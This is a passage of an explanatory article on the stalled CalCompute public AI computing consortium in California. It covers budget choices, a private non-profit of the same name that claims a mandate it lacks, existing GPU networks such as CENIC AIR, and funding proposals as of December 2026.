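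Those worries did affect small programmes. In March, the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises legislators on fiscal matters, recommended that they reject the $4 million for the Learning Lab, partly to help with deficits projected for later years. That money would have been a permanent commitment, whereas CalCompute's planning estimate was a one-time sum equal to less than a thousandth of the January shortfall. Building the cluster would have cost far more, but the 2026 budget did not have to pay for that.

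The state did fund other technology. StateScoop reported that the Franchise Tax Board, which collects state income tax, would receive $60 million in 2026–27 to continue replacing old systems. The Department of Technology received $1 million to modernise its internal operations, including a 20-year-old billing system, and the budget set aside $560,000 to help procurement staff with modernisation and generative AI purchases. In June, Newsom announced a contract that gave state agencies half-price access to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant.

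None of this proves that anyone weighed CalCompute against these items and turned it down. SB 53 made the consortium conditional on funding, so GovOps could leave it out of its requests without breaking the law or giving a reason.

### No sign of an official consortium

In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition was still inviting applications from people seeking its nomination for the consortium's 14 seats. The coalition said on its website that the consortium "has not yet been appointed".

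Since then, there has been no public sign of official appointments, meetings or a draft of the framework report. In August, the California Agency Reports entry for the report had no filing date, title or link. That would be normal for a report due in five months, so the empty entry alone is weak evidence of inaction. In December, Romo said that GovOps was originally expected to assemble the consortium, and that the outside group stepped in when the budget left CalCompute out.

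### A private group with the same name

The group had already tried to raise money on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. It called itself CalCompute in the appeal and described itself as a non-profit, a coalition and "not a government agency". It directed donors to the California Compute website for details of its team. The UC CalCompute Coalition runs that site, and StateScoop also linked Romo's consortium to the site, so the three names seem to belong to one group or to several that overlap heavily.

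The non-profit asked for $3,700 for access to language models and $10,000 to rent computing power. It would use the models to summarise documents, research the current landscape and test its arguments. The rented computing would go to its own researchers and to outsiders without their own, for work such as reproducing published results and checking how well openly available models resist misuse.

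The $13,700 total is less than a hundredth of GovOps's $2.5 million estimate. Part of the gap exists because GovOps included staff and expert contractors, while the non-profit's appeal covers only software and computing. But $13,700 is still a very small budget for working out what a public cluster would cost to build and run.

The non-profit planned the report in three phases, which together follow the list in SB 53 closely:

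| Phase | Subject | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing computing in California; costs and funding | September 2026 |
| 2 | Governance and rules for use | October 2026 |
| 3 | Workforce and partnerships | December 2026 |
| Final report | Delivery to the Legislature | 1 January 2027 |

One of its questions for the first phase was at what point owning machines becomes cheaper than renting them. SB 53 already specified a fully owned platform, so an official consortium would have had less freedom to recommend renting. An honest answer would still help legislators, who would have to decide whether ownership was worth the price.

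The appeal is less accurate about the group's legal standing. The non-profit wrote that "Our report is due to the California legislature" and that it had "both the expertise and the mandate" for the work. SB 53 gives no private group a mandate, and a group can't take the place of the official 14-member consortium by volunteering. The text that CounselStack reproduces requires GovOps to submit "a report from the consortium".

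Romo said that GovOps "gave us their blessing", which StateScoop described as the agency's approval. GovOps does not seem to have published its own account. Even if Romo's account is right, GovOps cannot waive the appropriation condition or make appointments that belong to legislative leaders.

The group may send its report to legislators, who may use it, but the report would not count as the framework report or relieve GovOps of any later duty. If the Legislature funded the official consortium in 2027, GovOps would still have to help set it up and submit the consortium's report.

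The group's members have relevant experience. They include researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the University of Southern California, and people from New York's Empire AI. Romo told StateScoop that the January report would show which institutions and communities across the state have computing capacity, who still needs it and how they could share it. The group hopes to keep this map up to date after the report. This sounds more like a survey of existing resources than a design for a new cluster, although the fundraising appeal promised both.

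The shared name has already caused confusion. StateScoop attributed the group's work to "the state's initiative for public cloud computing", and said only later in the article that the group was independent. Newsom's office had made the mistake easier in 2025 by calling the consortium CalCompute in its signing announcement. A legislator who receives a "CalCompute Consortium" report in January could reasonably assume that the state commissioned it.

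### Public computing without CalCompute

California already has some shared public computing. CENIC, a non-profit that runs a high-speed network for the state's schools, colleges and universities, operates CENIC AIR, which lets members use GPUs on one another's campuses. In March 2026, CENIC AIR had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses (Bruch, 2026, *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms*), making it about a fifth the size of the federal pilot.

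CENIC reported that an average of 600 of those GPUs were unallocated in 2025. If the network was about the same size then, more than half of its GPUs were free on average. This counts against the argument that California's researchers mainly lack chips.

Idle GPUs on the CENIC AIR network do not refute the argument for CalCompute, because different kinds of research need different amounts of computing. CENIC justifies the network by arguing that a few GPUs can be enough for researchers at less well-funded universities to compete. It cites work on cleaning up images, classifying immune cells and sequencing reptile genomes at three California State University campuses, all done with modest amounts of GPU time. But training a mid-sized language model takes many fast chips working closely together, and GPUs scattered over 20 campuses are poorly suited to that. The idle chips suggest that some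 researchers need help finding and using what exists, while others need a large machine that CENIC AIR does not provide. An official consortium could have clarified these needs in its survey of existing infrastructure.

In *The Future of Learning and Generative Artificial Intelligence Budget Request*, the California Community Colleges ask the state for $9 million in one-time money and $12 million a year, starting in 2027–28, to open the CENIC AIR network to all 116 colleges. The one-time money would buy hardware designed for inference, which means running already-trained AI models. The annual money would pay for power, hosting, staff and technical training.

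The colleges argue that this would cost a fraction of what commercial services charge and would keep student data away from vendors. They do not mention the idle GPUs, and legislators might ask why the colleges can't start with those. One good reason may be that a tutoring service used by thousands of students at once needs reliable capacity, which spare research chips might not offer.

The proposal would partly meet CalCompute's aim of wider access, but it would do much less for researchers like Biderman's, who need to train their own models. It has a practical advantage over CalCompute because the colleges have named the network, the partners and the price.

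UC has moved more slowly. In November 2026, it was considering a similar network but had made no formal proposal, Adam Echelman reported in inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). California State University described "initial conversations" with UC and the community colleges about working together on AI. UC also announced another deal to give students ChatGPT, but a spokesperson said the purchasing terms were not final. Under its previous contract with OpenAI, UC paid at least $10 per user per month.

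UC's plans matter for CalCompute because SB 53 names UC as the preferred host. If the university builds a network with the other two systems, a future consortium could propose expanding it instead of building a new one. UC might equally decide it doesn't need a second network.

New York took the opposite order, funding Empire AI before it had a complete design. Governor Kathy Hochul secured state money in the 2024 budget, and the $400 million plan combined about $275 million from the state with contributions from universities and private donors. Researchers began using a smaller first machine at the University at Buffalo later that year, before Wiener had introduced SB 53. New York could move quickly because it had already chosen a site and lined up partners. Planning first, as California is doing, carries less risk of buying the wrong machines, but only if someone funds the planning.

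### December 2026

With less than four weeks left before 1 January, an official framework report was no longer realistic, and the law did not require the report without an appropriation. Legislators would have had to pass an appropriation, and three appointing authorities fill 14 seats, before anyone could begin writing.

In its November report on AI safety, GovOps proposed funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, according to StateScoop. These outside bodies assess AI systems for safety under a framework that Newsom had recently signed into law as SB 813. Suggesting a source of funding for the cluster is one of the tasks that SB 53 gives to the consortium.

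A surcharge would not draw on the state's general budget, and it would address part of the Future of Life Institute's earlier concern about donations, because a company can't attach conditions to a compulsory charge. But nobody knows how much it would raise, and a cluster needs steady money for power, staff and new chips. According to the Governor of California's announcement of the report, the state was still setting up the verification system. The income would depend on how much testing developers bought. Legislators would also have to approve the charge and appropriate the proceeds.

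Romo supported the recommendations but called safety oversight "such a small aspect" of the group's goal of giving communities some control over the technology. The two aims could compete for the same machines. If researchers reserve a cluster for testing the largest commercial models, a community college or small non-profit would get less time on it.

Newsom leaves office in early January 2027, so his successor will send the Legislature the next budget proposal. If legislators then fund the consortium, the new governor's GovOps secretary will choose most of its members.
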